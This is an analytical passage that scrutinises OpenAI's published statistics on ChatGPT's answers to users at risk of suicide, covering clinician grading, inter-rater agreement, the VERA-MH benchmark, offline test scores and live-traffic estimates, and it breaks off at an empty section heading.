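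InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026) gives a longer list of the figures and adds that nearly 1.2 million teenagers used a tool for visualising mathematics and science in one week. Neither account mentions a rate of suicidal conversations. The coverage mentions suicide because Common Sense Media published a test of ChatGPT's alerts to parents on the same day. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) is mainly about that test.

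With no newer rate available, people keep multiplying OpenAI's 0.15% by the latest number of weekly users. In the autumn of 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* used 800 million users and got 1.2 million people, as Platformer had. *AI in Psychotherapy* used 900 million and got 1.3 million, much as NPR did. The same article says that 12 million of 2.4 billion weekly messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At OpenAI's rate of 0.05%, the number would be 1.2 million such messages. However, the 2.4 billion is probably a daily total, since Chatterji and colleagues counted 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. If so, the weekly number would be about 8 million.

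If the share stayed at 0.15%, 1.2 billion weekly users would mean 1.8 million people. The increase over time from 1.2 to 1.3 to 1.8 million would come entirely from growth in the number of users, though it would look like a worsening crisis.

The rate may not have stayed constant. The 400 million users who would bring ChatGPT from 800 million users to 1.2 billion may differ from the earlier ones in age, country and reasons for using it. If signs of suicidal planning were half as common among them, the number of users showing such signs would be 1.5 million instead of 1.8 million. If they were twice as common, it would be 2.4 million. Existing users may also have changed their habits. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every day has more chances to mention a plan in a given week than someone who opens it once, so heavier use can raise the weekly rate. The rate would also rise if people began to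 tell ChatGPT things they used to type into a search engine, even if no more of them were in danger.

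## How clinicians defined and graded good answers

The weekly rates show how often people who may be in danger write to ChatGPT, but not how well it answers them. To judge that, OpenAI needed a written standard, people to apply it and a set of answers to grade. It has published part of the standard and a summary of the grades, but little about how the grading worked.

### From definition to training

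In its October post, OpenAI describes a five-step process. It maps the possible kinds of harm, then begins measuring them with tests, data from real conversations and user research. It reviews its definitions and policies with outside experts in mental health and safety. It then trains the model further and changes the product to reduce unsafe outcomes. Finally, it measures again and makes further changes where needed.

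OpenAI builds and revises its taxonomies as it works, and uses them both to teach the model how to answer and to track how well it answers before and after release. A model trained on a taxonomy will tend to score well against it, whether or not the taxonomy describes good care. Better compliance therefore shows that the training worked, but showing that OpenAI trained the right behaviour requires outside judgement.

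Clinicians could use their own judgement when they reviewed the definitions and again when they graded finished answers. The grading is the stronger check, provided they relied on that judgement. OpenAI says the graders decided whether each answer was desirable or undesirable, but it doesn't say whether they had the taxonomies to refer to. If they did, they measured how closely ChatGPT follows OpenAI's guide; otherwise, their grades are closer to an independent clinical opinion, and some disagreement among them is to be expected.

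### The public rules

OpenAI has not published the taxonomies, or the detailed policies that its automated graders apply. Outsiders can read the Model Spec, which is much more general. In the 27 October version, OpenAI (2025) counts non-public company policies among the information a model may have to keep confidential.

Two sections of the Model Spec deal with suicide. The first, "Do not encourage self-harm, delusions, or mania", has the highest level of authority, so neither developers nor users can override it. The model must not encourage or enable self-harm. It should convey that the user is not alone and that people and resources can help. If the user is in imminent danger, it should always advise them to seek help immediately.

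The same section covers indirect signs of risk, which OpenAI says get closer attention in the October revision. The model should respond in the same supportive way when the context "strongly suggests a credible risk", even if the user never mentions suicide. Such context can include veiled remarks or ambiguous statements with worrying details. In one example, a user describes a personal misfortune and then asks a question that would be harmless on its own. Offering sympathy and then answering the question as usual is a violation, because it ignores what the misfortune and the question may mean together.

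OpenAI does not say how strong the suggestion of risk has to be. A model that responds to very weak signs will offer crisis lines to people who have merely had a bad day, while one that responds only to strong signs will miss people who never say outright what they mean.

The second section, "Support users in mental health discussions", is a default with less authority. The model should acknowledge the user's feelings without judgement, encourage them to seek more support where appropriate, and offer crisis resources, ideally local. It should not diagnose, recommend specific treatments, give unrealistic reassurance or pretend to know what the person is going through.

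OpenAI illustrates this with a user in the United States who says they might kill themselves. The approved answer acknowledges their distress, suggests talking to someone they trust and lists two crisis services. OpenAI rejects three other answers. One urges the user to be positive and another changes the subject. The third opens with a statement that the model is not a therapist, then refers the user to a suicide hotline. Under OpenAI's standard, an answer can therefore give the right resource and still fail because of how it treats the person.

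OpenAI also says in this section that the model "should never change or quit the conversation". Adam Raine's parents object to this instruction in an amended complaint, Platformer reports, alleging that OpenAI weakened its self-harm safeguards to keep users engaged. But there is a clinical case for the rule. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer from the non-profit Partnership on AI, argues that a chatbot that cuts off a person in crisis effectively abandons them, which may itself be harmful. The parents' objection is stronger for long conversations, where OpenAI admits that its safeguards can weaken, because staying in the conversation helps only if the model's later answers are as safe as its first.

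### The clinicians and what they did

OpenAI draws its clinicians from the Global Physician Network, which it also used for HealthBench, its test of how well models answer health questions. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI said the network had more than 250 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. More than 90 of them, across 30 countries, had contributed to its mental health research, and they included psychiatrists, paediatricians and general practitioners. On 27 October, OpenAI said the network had nearly 300 physicians and psychologists. More than 170 of them, working in psychiatry, psychology and primary care, had supported its recent mental health work.

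The number of contributors on mental health grew by about 80 in eight weeks, while the whole network grew by fewer than 50. Unless OpenAI changed how it counted, at least 30 or so of the additional contributors must already have been members. It may have changed its count, since it described the network as physicians in September and as physicians and psychologists in October. Clinicians who joined the work after 3 October could have graded the October model but not shaped its training.

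OpenAI lists four kinds of work and says that each of the 170 did at least one of them:

- writing ideal answers to prompts about mental health
- producing their own clinical analyses of the model's answers
- rating the safety of answers from different models
- giving general guidance and feedback

OpenAI says that "psychiatrists and psychologists" reviewed more than 1,800 answers, but doesn't say how many reviewers there were or when the review took place. Platformer wrote that 170 physicians and psychologists reviewed the answers before the new model's release, but 170 is not the number of graders.

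It is also unclear whether the people who wrote ideal answers were among the graders. If they were, and OpenAI trained the October model on those answers, they might have favoured it because it had learned to answer as they would.

OpenAI calls the graders "independent mental health clinicians". In its posts about the network, it does not explain how it selects members, whether it pays them or what it means by "independent". It also does not say whether the graders knew which model had written each answer, how many graded each one, or how it settled disagreements. Companies and universities routinely pay expert raters, so payment alone would not discredit the verdicts. It would be more serious if the graders could tell the models apart, since they might expect the newer one to do better. They might recognise GPT-4o by its style even with the names removed.

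OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a different group on 14 October. The council advises OpenAI on broad questions, such as what healthy use of AI looks like and how parental controls should work. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*, it began with eight members, many of them researchers who study how technology affects mental health or young people. By June 2026 OpenAI's page listed six members and no longer included Sara Johansen of Stanford or Andrew Przybylski of Oxford.

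OpenAI had informally consulted many of the council's members earlier in the year, but the council first met in person after the October model had begun to reach users. OpenAI has clinicians and researchers in the Global Physician Network test ChatGPT's answers, so the council's reputation doesn't make the 52% result more credible. OpenAI says it remains responsible for its decisions, whatever the council advises.

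For a later revision of the Model Spec, the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of principles for users under 18, according to OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*.

### What a 52% fall means

In challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide, the clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI gives a sample size of 630 but doesn't say what it counted. The reduction was 39% for psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms (n = 677) and 42% for emotional reliance (n = 507).

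The three samples add up to 1,814, which matches OpenAI's statement that clinicians reviewed "more than 1,800 model responses", so n probably counts individual answers across all the models compared. If n counted conversations, each answered by two models, the clinicians would have graded more than 3,600 answers. If OpenAI split the sample of 630 evenly between GPT-4o and the October model, the 52% figure is based on about 315 answers from each.

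OpenAI did not publish the share of undesired answers for either model. A relative fall of 52% could mean that the October model gave undesired answers in 24% of hard cases, down from 50%, or in 4.8%, down from 10%.

The starting rate also affects how precise the result is. With 315 answers from each model, if the rate of undesired answers fell from 50% to 24%, the 95% interval for the relative fall would be roughly 40% to 62%. If the rate fell from 10% to 4.8%, there would be only about 32 and 15 undesired answers, and the interval would be roughly 13% to 73%. Both calculations treat the answers as independent. The intervals could be narrower if both models answered the same conversations.

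The clinicians' results also don't show how serious the undesirable answers were. OpenAI's Model Spec sometimes marks a sample answer as having "minor issues", a label between compliant and violation, but the clinicians' results have only two categories, desirable and undesirable. If answers with minor issues counted as undesirable, most of the improvement could have come from changes in tone or wording, with dangerous answers almost as common as before. Most of it could also have come from a drop in dangerous answers. A separate count of dangerous answers would show which of these happened.

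The 52% fall is measured against GPT-4o, so it includes any improvement from GPT-5's launch as well as from the October update. If the launch had cut undesired answers about suicide by 25%, roughly the improvement OpenAI claimed in August for mental health emergencies, the October update would need to cut the remainder by only 36% to bring the total fall to 52%. This calculation is only an illustration, because OpenAI used different tests for the two claims. The 65% fall in undesired answers in live traffic is relative to the August model, so the 52% cannot confirm it.

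### How far the graders agreed

OpenAI reports that pairs of experts gave the same verdict on 71% to 77% of answers. Platformer described the same result as experts disagreeing up to 29% of the time on whether an answer was desirable.

Raw agreement makes graders look more consistent than they are, because two people who mark answers at random will sometimes agree. Suppose each of two clinicians calls 30% of answers undesired. By chance alone, both would say "undesired" for 9% of the answers (0.3 × 0.3) and "desired" for 49% (0.7 × 0.7), a total of 58%. Cohen's kappa, the measure that Chatterji and colleagues used to check their classifiers, corrects for this:

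kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

At 71% observed agreement, kappa is (0.71 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.31. At 77% it is about 0.45. The clinicians therefore achieved between a third and a half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. The result depends on the share of undesired answers, which OpenAI has not published:

| Share of answers each clinician calls undesired | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa at 71% agreement | Kappa at 77% agreement |
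|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68% | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 25% | 62.5% | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| 30% | 58% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |

OpenAI calls the reliability "fair" without saying which scale it used. On the widely used Landis and Koch scale, fair means a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40, which would fit a share of about 25%. On Cicchetti's scale, which is also common, it means 0.40 to 0.59, which would fit a share of about 50%.

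*MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of how language models behave as counsellors, shows how much correcting for chance agreement can lower a score. Two experts judged whether the counsellor's behaviour in 100 sample dialogues was harmful, and the researchers compared their verdicts with a language model's. Raw agreement was 77.9% to 86.8%, but kappa, the corrected score, was only 0.327 to 0.387.

OpenAI's agreement figures also give a minimum for the missing failure rates. The lowest level of disagreement it reports between clinicians is 23%. When two clinicians disagree about an answer, one of them has called it undesired, so each clinician must have called at least 11.5% of all the answers undesired on average. If each model supplied half the answers, a 52% fall from GPT-4o's rate means that rate was at least about 15%, which would rule out a drop from 10% to 4.8%. This reasoning fails if OpenAI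 measured agreement on a different set of answers, or if it counted an answer as undesired only when several clinicians said so.

If the graders disagreed because of random mistakes, the 52% would understate the improvement, because some bad answers from the worse model would pass and some good answers from the better one would fail. For example, if each clinician wrongly judged 15% of answers at random, two clinicians would agree 74.5% of the time, which is within OpenAI's range. An observed fall in bad answers from 50% to 24% would then reflect a true fall from 50% to about 13%. The 52% could be too high if mistakes consistently favoured the newer model, or if lenient graders happened to see more of its answers. Blinding and random assignment would guard against both.

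### Why experts disagree and what that does to training

Predicting suicide is difficult even for a clinician who has the patient in the room. Saltz and Leibowicz wrote a primer for a workshop that Partnership on AI held at OpenAI's New York offices, with staff from AI companies among the participants. They describe risk assessment as an imperfect judgement that combines what a person says with their circumstances and history. Past attempts and self-harm are the strongest predictors, but most chatbots have no information about them. Saltz and Leibowicz also report that the industry has not agreed on what an appropriate answer is.

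People who grade an AI's answer have only the text, which may not show whether the user is in danger, but this doesn't explain all of their disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers to invented mental health prompts. The answers came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, and the psychiatrists did not know which model had written which. After practising together in a 90-minute session, each psychiatrist rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and potential harm.

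The psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight factors. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on individual factors and was 0.269 overall. So about 27% of the variation in overall scores reflected the answers, and the rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from measurement error.

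The disagreement was systematic. One psychiatrist rated an answer higher than the strictest colleague did in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. The strictest psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 on whether the model made its own limits clear. In interviews, one psychiatrist said that safety came first and tended to accept an answer that avoided harm. Another worried that a safe but cold answer would make a person close the chat and not try again, while the strictest emphasised cultural context.

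Jafari and colleagues found that psychiatrists disagreed most about a group of topics that included suicide and self-harm, and least about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In their abstract they rank suicide and self-harm first, but in their table answers that might reinforce hallucinations come slightly higher. The correlations make the differences look larger than they are. Scores for answers about suicidal thoughts deviated from the psychiatrists' average by 0.6 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. The intraclass correlation can also be low because the answers were of similar quality. Because the study had only three psychiatrists, it shows that this kind of disagreement exists but not how common it is in the profession.

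If OpenAI's clinicians differ in the same way, adding more of them will not produce a single correct standard. A larger panel averages out careless mistakes, but it cannot settle whether a safe but cold answer should pass. Jafari and colleagues warn that an average of such ratings may represent a view that none of the experts holds. A model trained on that average could learn to add something to please each rater to every answer, such as a disclaimer, a hotline and a few warm sentences.

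A written taxonomy can avoid this, because OpenAI can choose one approach and train the model to follow it consistently. OpenAI then makes the choice, whatever the clinicians advised. The taxonomies are unpublished, so outsiders can't see which approach it chose where the experts disagreed, or how many opposed it. OpenAI says it studies disagreement to learn where professional opinions differ. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told Platformer that the company needed "to do a lot more work with the experts" to find the ideal path.

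Some disagreement is also normal in psychiatry. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the American diagnostic manual in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis. OpenAI's kappa probably falls within that range. Its level of agreement is enough to detect a large difference between two models over hundreds of answers, but one clinician's verdict on one answer is weak evidence.

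### VERA-MH, a public standard

Spring Health, an American mental health company, has developed a test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. One language model plays a user with a given background and level of risk, and the chatbot replies over many turns. Another language model then grades the whole conversation. The grading guide and code are public, and Spring Health invited comments from clinicians, developers and people with experience of suicidal thoughts.

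The guide covers five areas: whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human help, converses supportively and stays within the limits of an AI. For each one, the grader chooses "Best Practice", "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm", "High Potential for Harm" or "Not Relevant" by answering a series of narrow, mostly yes-or-no questions. Belli and colleagues found that these questions made both clinicians and language models more consistent. The answers also show which failure led to a poor rating.

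*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version with human clinicians. The researchers used ten simulated user profiles to generate 90 conversations, 30 each with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The six licensed clinicians were two psychologists and four counsellors or therapists. Three of them graded each conversation independently, without knowing which chatbot had produced it.

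The researchers measured the clinicians' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and is similar to kappa but allows for more than two raters. It was 0.77 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.82). Pairs of clinicians disagreed on 229 of 1,350 comparisons, so their raw agreement was 83%. That is only six points above the top of OpenAI's range, but agreement by chance is much less likely with four possible ratings than with two. Given how often the clinicians used each rating, chance would produce about 28% agreement, and (0.83 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) is roughly 0.77.

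This suggests that clear, narrow questions can make clinicians much more consistent, though the questions probably account for less of the consistency than the study suggests. All six graders worked for Spring Health, had trained together, and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that shared working habits may have raised the figure. High agreement also doesn't show that the grades are right, because graders who follow the same mistaken rules will still agree.

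Serious disagreements remained. The most common, at 27.5% of mismatches, was between the two extreme ratings, "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm". One reason is that the worst problem in a conversation determines the rating for each question, so two clinicians who differ on a single point can give opposite ratings.

VERA-MH and OpenAI's public rules also differ on what a good answer contains. Under VERA-MH, a chatbot that sees possible risk should ask at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts. Failing to clarify the risk counts as "High Potential for Harm". GPT-4o, acting as the grader, gave that verdict in half of the 90 conversations. In the Model Spec, OpenAI asks the model to explore what the user is experiencing, but its approved answer to the user who says they might kill themselves contains no direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts.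 A chatbot that always answered that way could follow OpenAI's rules and still fail this part of VERA-MH. However, this is only one sample answer, and a model could ask later in the conversation.

The study does not independently check the 52% result. Bentley and colleagues combine the three chatbots' safety ratings in the main article and give the breakdown by chatbot in a supplement. They report that clinicians agreed most when grading GPT-4o, although the differences were within the margin of error. In practice runs, clinicians had graded longer answers with more parts less consistently. Belli and colleagues' main results cover later models, including GPT-5.4, but not GPT-4o.

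Spring Health paid for the validation study, and everyone who wrote it works for the company and owns shares in it. Because the company provides human care, it has a commercial interest in a guide that scores chatbots higher for sending people to such care, although crisis guidelines recommend the same thing. The company has published the simulated conversations and the clinicians' ratings, so other clinicians can grade the same conversations and compare the results.

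## What the test scores and the live-traffic estimate show

Clinicians graded about 1,800 answers for OpenAI. Most of its other figures on the quality of ChatGPT's answers come from automatically graded tests, which use conversations OpenAI picked because they were difficult. Of the October 2025 figures on how well ChatGPT answers people who raise suicide, only the 65% fall concerns real conversations.

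### How an offline test works

OpenAI uses "offline evaluation" to mean a test outside live use. The model under test responds to a set of difficult conversations, and an automated grader checks each response against the relevant policy. The score is the share of responses that pass. For the tests in its October addendum, OpenAI built the sets around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well.

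OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the safety document for the next version of the model, describes the test conversations in more detail. They are typically very long, and their earlier turns contain undesired answers from past models, so the model under test has to respond differently in a conversation that an older model has already mishandled. This makes the test severe but also artificial, since a better model might never have let the conversation go that way.

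OpenAI tests its models on hard cases because they rarely fail easy ones. If a model fails in 1% of ordinary conversations, a test on 1,000 of them produces about ten failures, too few to tell whether the next version is better. A test on 1,000 hard cases with a 23% failure rate produces 230. OpenAI also has an older, easier set of tests, but its models had come so close to full marks that the set was no longer much use for measuring progress.

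The failure rates on hard cases do not measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. Suppose that 2% of conversations about suicide are as hard as the ones in the test, and that a model fails in 23% of those and 1% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is about 1.4%. If the next version fails in only 9% of the hard conversations but does no better on the others, the overall rate falls to about 1.2%. The failure rate would then fall by 61% on the test but by only about a fifth in real use. The 2% and 1% figures are invented, as OpenAI has not published the real ones.

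The choice of conversations can also favour the newer model. If two equally good models each failed in 100 of the same 10,000 conversations, but made different mistakes, the first would score zero on a test made up of its own failures and the second would score close to 100%. OpenAI's sets are presumably less extreme, but any test built around an old model's failures will exaggerate its successor's progress to some degree. The effect is probably strongest for the two sets that were new in October, on psychosis or mania and on emotional reliance, and weaker for the addendum's older self-harm tests.

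Automated graders also make mistakes. In the system card for GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, OpenAI traced a low score on hateful content to requests to translate offensive text. Its policies allow such translations, so the grader had failed acceptable answers. OpenAI gave no error rate for its self-harm graders in either of the October documents.

The scores measure only the model, not all of ChatGPT. OpenAI says in its card for GPT-5.5 Instant that it runs these tests without system-level safeguards. In ChatGPT, classifiers that block an answer or a router that sends the message to another model may also protect users.

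### The October scores

On more than 1,000 challenging conversations about suicide and self-harm, the automated grader passed 77% of the August model's answers and 91% of the October model's. The failure rate fell from 23% to 9%, a reduction of 61%. With 1,000 conversations, the 95% interval for that reduction is roughly 51% to 69%, if the conversations are independent. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

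The addendum's self-harm tests show smaller reductions in failures. On "self-harm/intent", the score rose from 0.874 to 0.933, so failures fell about 47%, from 12.6% to 6.7%. On "self-harm/instructions", it rose from 0.805 to 0.890, so failures fell about 44%, from 19.5% to 11.0%. Judging by their names, the first test uses messages from people who say they mean to harm themselves and the second uses requests for instructions, but OpenAI does not define either one.

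The definition of a pass is less clear, because the post and the addendum seem to use different standards. In the post, OpenAI describes the 91% as the share of answers that comply with its desired behaviour. In the addendum, the not_unsafe score is the share of answers that contain nothing its policy disallows. An answer can leave out a crisis line or sound cold without containing anything disallowed.

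For the other two conditions, however, OpenAI seems to use "compliance" and "not_unsafe" to describe the same numbers. For psychosis/mania, the post gives compliance of 27% and 92%, and the addendum gives not_unsafe scores of 0.273 and 0.926. For emotional reliance, the post gives 50% and 97%, and the addendum gives 0.507 and 0.976. All four percentages are the addendum's scores rounded down.

If the 91% is also a not_unsafe score, then 9% of the October model's answers on this test contained something OpenAI forbids, which is worse than lacking something it wants. But the post's suicide figures, 77% for the August model and 91% for the October model, match neither self-harm row in the addendum. Averaging the two rows gives 84% for August and 91% for October. The post's figures probably come from a separate test or a different mix of conversations.

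OpenAI also tested both models with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The addendum reports jailbreak scores for four groups of topics, but self-harm is not one of them, so it offers no evidence on how well the October model resists disguised requests for self-harm instructions.

### Two sets of scores for the same models

Sixteen days after the addendum, OpenAI published a second set of scores for the August and October models as a baseline for GPT-5.1, and these scores differ from the first set.

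| Test | Published | August model | October model | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm: intent | October 2025 | 0.874 | 0.933 | 47% fewer |
| Self-harm: intent | November 2025 | 0.893 | 0.893 | None |
| Self-harm: instructions | October 2025 | 0.805 | 0.890 | 44% fewer |
| Self-harm: instructions | November 2025 | 0.858 | 0.943 | 60% fewer |
| Self-harm: text with an image | October 2025 | 0.994 | 0.994 | None |
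| Self-harm: text with an image | November 2025 | 0.983 | 0.975 | 47% more |

In the November scores, the October model is no better than the August model on intent. Its advantage on instructions is larger than before, but it does slightly worse when the user adds an image, with a failure rate of 2.5% compared with 1.7% for the August model. The image result matters least, because both rates are so low that a few answers could account for the difference.

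OpenAI does not appear to have published an explanation. It may have changed the test conversations. It did reorganise some of the tests. The October table has separate rows for threatening and non-violent hate, while the November table has one row for hate and a new one for violence. The self-harm rows kept their names, but their contents may have changed too.

OpenAI may also have changed the grader or the policy that the grader applies. It revised the Model Spec's section on self-harm on the day it published the addendum. A stricter or more lenient grader would tend to move both models' scores in the same direction, as happened on the instructions test, where both rose by 0.053. But on the intent test, the August model's score rose by 0.019 while the October model's fell by 0.040. A new set of conversations could produce that pattern, because some conversations would suit one model better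 than the other.

The difference could also be due to chance. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and the grader may not always reach the same verdict. How much this matters depends on the size of the test sets, which OpenAI does not give. Some may be small. The extremism scores in the November table are exactly what models would get on a set of 90 conversations if they passed 83, 88, 89 or all of them. The Instant models' scores on intent would fit a set of 121, although many larger sets would fit too. A difference of 0.040 is about five conversations in a set of 121 and could easily be chance, but it would be hard to attribute to chance in a set of 1,000.

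A change in the models themselves is less likely. OpenAI warned in 2026 that scores for earlier models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those published at launch. But both 2025 tables name the versions by date, so the models should be the same, unless OpenAI tested them with different settings.

The jailbreak scores changed far more. In October the August model scored between 0.926 and 0.967 on each of the four topic groups. In November its single overall score was 0.683, lower than any possible average of the four. OpenAI must have altered that test considerably, so it may also have changed the self-harm tests in the same period.

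The tests may have changed, so it is safer to compare models within one table than across the two. Both tables support the October model's improvement on requests for instructions, but only one shows an improvement on intent. The weaker evidence on intent is more worrying because the 0.15% figure is about planning and intent.

### The 65% fall in live conversations

To estimate the 65% fall in ChatGPT's failure rate in live traffic, OpenAI had to find conversations about suicide and self-harm, grade ChatGPT's answers, and compare the failure rates before and after the changes. It does not describe how it did this or give either rate.

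Some detection errors, such as flagging harmless conversations by mistake, may have little effect on the estimated 65% reduction. If half the flagged conversations are false alarms and ChatGPT answers all of those well, the measured failure rates before and after the changes would both be half their true level, but the reduction would still be 65%.

Missed conversations are a bigger problem. The classifier probably misses the conversations with the subtlest signs of risk, and ChatGPT may overlook the danger in the same conversations, since OpenAI uses its taxonomies both to train the model and to track its answers. Bad answers in conversations the classifier misses aren't counted in the failure rate. The 65% could therefore be too high for people who only hint at their intentions, even if it is right for people who state them plainly.

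A change in detection could also lower the measured failure rate on its own. Suppose ChatGPT answers badly in 20% of severe conversations and 2% of mild ones. OpenAI first measures 1,000 severe conversations. Later, with a more sensitive classifier, it measures 1,000 severe and 1,000 mild ones. The failure rate drops from 20% to 11%, although ChatGPT answers as it did before. OpenAI says it is continuously working to improve its detection of these conversations, but it does not say whether it used the same classifier for both measurements.

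Grading errors may instead make the measured improvement smaller than the real one. If the grader wrongly fails 2% of good answers, a true fall in failures from 10% to 3.5%, or 65%, would be measured as a fall from 11.8% to 5.4%, or 54%.

OpenAI is also less specific about the cause of the fall for suicide than for the other conditions. It credits the latest GPT-5 update with reductions of 65% for psychosis and mania and about 80% for emotional reliance. For suicide, the fall coincided with both the update and additional safeguards, which OpenAI does not list. Elsewhere in the post, it mentions wider access to crisis hotlines, reminders to take breaks, and rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Rerouting alone can lower the failure rate, even if no model has improved, because some people get their answers from a safer model. The 65% reduction for suicide is therefore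 best read as an estimate for the whole set of changes.

OpenAI observed the drop during the rollout, so it probably compared an earlier period with a later one, and other things may have changed between them. For example, more people may have written to ChatGPT about suicide out of curiosity or to test it after the press coverage of the Raines' lawsuit, and their conversations may have been easier to answer well.

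The number of people affected depends on the starting rate, which is unknown. If 10% of the 1.2 million users had received an answer that fell short, a 65% reduction would cut the number from 120,000 to 42,000 a week. If the starting rate was 1%, the number would fall from 12,000 to 4,200.

This example treats the failure rate as a share of users, but OpenAI measures it as a share of answers, and one person may receive several. Suppose each person gets eight relevant answers in a week, and each answer has an independent 10% chance of falling short. About 57% of people would get at least one bad answer, compared with about 25% if the chance were 3.5%. The share of people who get a bad answer would fall by 56%, while the failure rate per answer would fall by 65%. Bad answers probably cluster in the same conversations, which would make both percentages of people lower.

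The hard tests offer some check on the live estimates, because OpenAI reported both kinds of result for three conditions.

| Condition | Fall in failures on the hard test | Estimated fall in live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | About 80% |

The 61% and 65% in the first row are close, but this agreement for suicide may be a coincidence. In the other two rows, the test results are much more favourable than the live-traffic estimates, perhaps because OpenAI built those test sets around the older model's failures. If rerouting and other safeguards contributed to the live figure for suicide, it would naturally be the higher of the two, because the tests measure the model alone.

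### What the GPT-5.1 experiments add

OpenAI gave slightly more detail about its live measurements when it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Before the launch, it ran A/B tests, in which different users get different versions at the same time. This comparison is fairer than one between two periods because news events and changes in what people write affect both groups.

In early measurements, GPT-5.1 Instant did neither better nor worse than the October model on self-harm and suicide. OpenAI had low statistical confidence in this result. It said such measurements have wide error bars because undesired answers in sensitive situations are extremely rare and the A/B tests are relatively small.

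Confidence intervals can be wide even when each of two groups has a million users. At a rate of 0.15%, 1,500 people in each group would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week. If each gets one relevant answer and 5% of those answers fall short, each group has 75 bad answers. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the difference then runs from about 27% fewer bad answers to about 37% more, so a "neutral" result could be compatible with a sizeable improvement or decline.

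This problem probably affects the 65% estimate less if OpenAI used all of ChatGPT's traffic, which would contain hundreds of times as many cases as a small experiment. But OpenAI gave no error interval, and more data would not correct a classifier that consistently misses the same kind of conversation.

The GPT-5.1 results also give reason not to read much into small differences on the hard tests. On psychosis and mania, GPT-5.1 Instant scored lower than the October model in the offline test (0.883 against 0.944), but early live measurements showed a slight improvement. On emotional reliance, both kinds of measurement pointed to a decline. OpenAI says the two capture different things, since live measurements can pick up changes in how people use the model, while the offline tests are closer to a worst case. It planned to keep measuring live traffic after the launch to decide whether more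 protection was needed, such as routing to specific safer models.

### Tests of long conversations

OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation went on. In October it reported that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" on a new set of long conversations, based on real situations and selected because failure was likely. A caption in the October post describes the test more narrowly, as long conversations in which users ask for instructions for self-harm or suicide. According to the caption, the October model was safer in these conversations and its safety held up better as they went on.

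It is unclear whether the 95% is a share of conversations or of answers. If it is a share of conversations, the model failed in fewer than one in 20. The risk for each user is greater if it is a share of answers. If each answer independently had a 5% chance of failing, about 92% of conversations with 50 answers would contain at least one failure.

In May 2026 OpenAI reported on a different kind of test, in which a request seems harmless on its own but is dangerous given something the user wrote earlier. OpenAI said its updates had improved "safe-response performance" by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it did not give the rates before or after the updates.

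Such a claim usually means that the share of safe answers grew by half, for example from 60% to 90%. In that case, the share was at most two-thirds before the update, since it cannot now exceed 100%, and the older version failed at least a third of these tests. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the earlier share was at most half. If it meant that failures fell by half, the figure puts no limit on the earlier failure rate. On either of the first two readings, ChatGPT still had serious trouble before the update with a kind of long conversation that October's 95% figure did not cover.

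OpenAI gave a separate figure of 39% for safe responses when the warning signs and the later request are in different conversations. In those cases, the model needs some record of the earlier conversation.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced new methods for simulating long conversations about mental health, and it later reported results in the system card for GPT-5.5 Instant. In the standard tests, the grader checks only the model's last answer. In the simulated conversations, which OpenAI calls dynamic, the grader checks every answer, and the score is the share that comply with policy. This is a more realistic test of whether a model stays safe, because the model continues from its own earlier answers rather than those of an older model.

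A test of this type probably produced two figures reported in October 2026. Digital Trends, citing a Wall Street Journal report of 10 October, wrote that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of answers in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. The article does not name the models, and it is unclear where OpenAI first published the figures. Both figures are shares of answers, as in the GPT-5.5 Instant card.

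A rise from 86% to 99% means failures fell from 14% to 1%, or by about 93%. That would be a large improvement, but its effect on whole conversations depends on how the failures are distributed. In simulated conversations with 50 answers each, a 1% failure rate could mean that the model breaks the rules in every answer of one conversation in 100 and never in the others. If the failures are scattered at random, about 40% of the conversations contain at least one. One bad answer may be enough to harm a person in danger, so the share of conversations without any failure would be more informative than the share of answers without one.

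The 99% is also not comparable with the 91% or the 95% from October 2025, because the conversations, the scoring method and probably the models are different.

### The 2026 system cards

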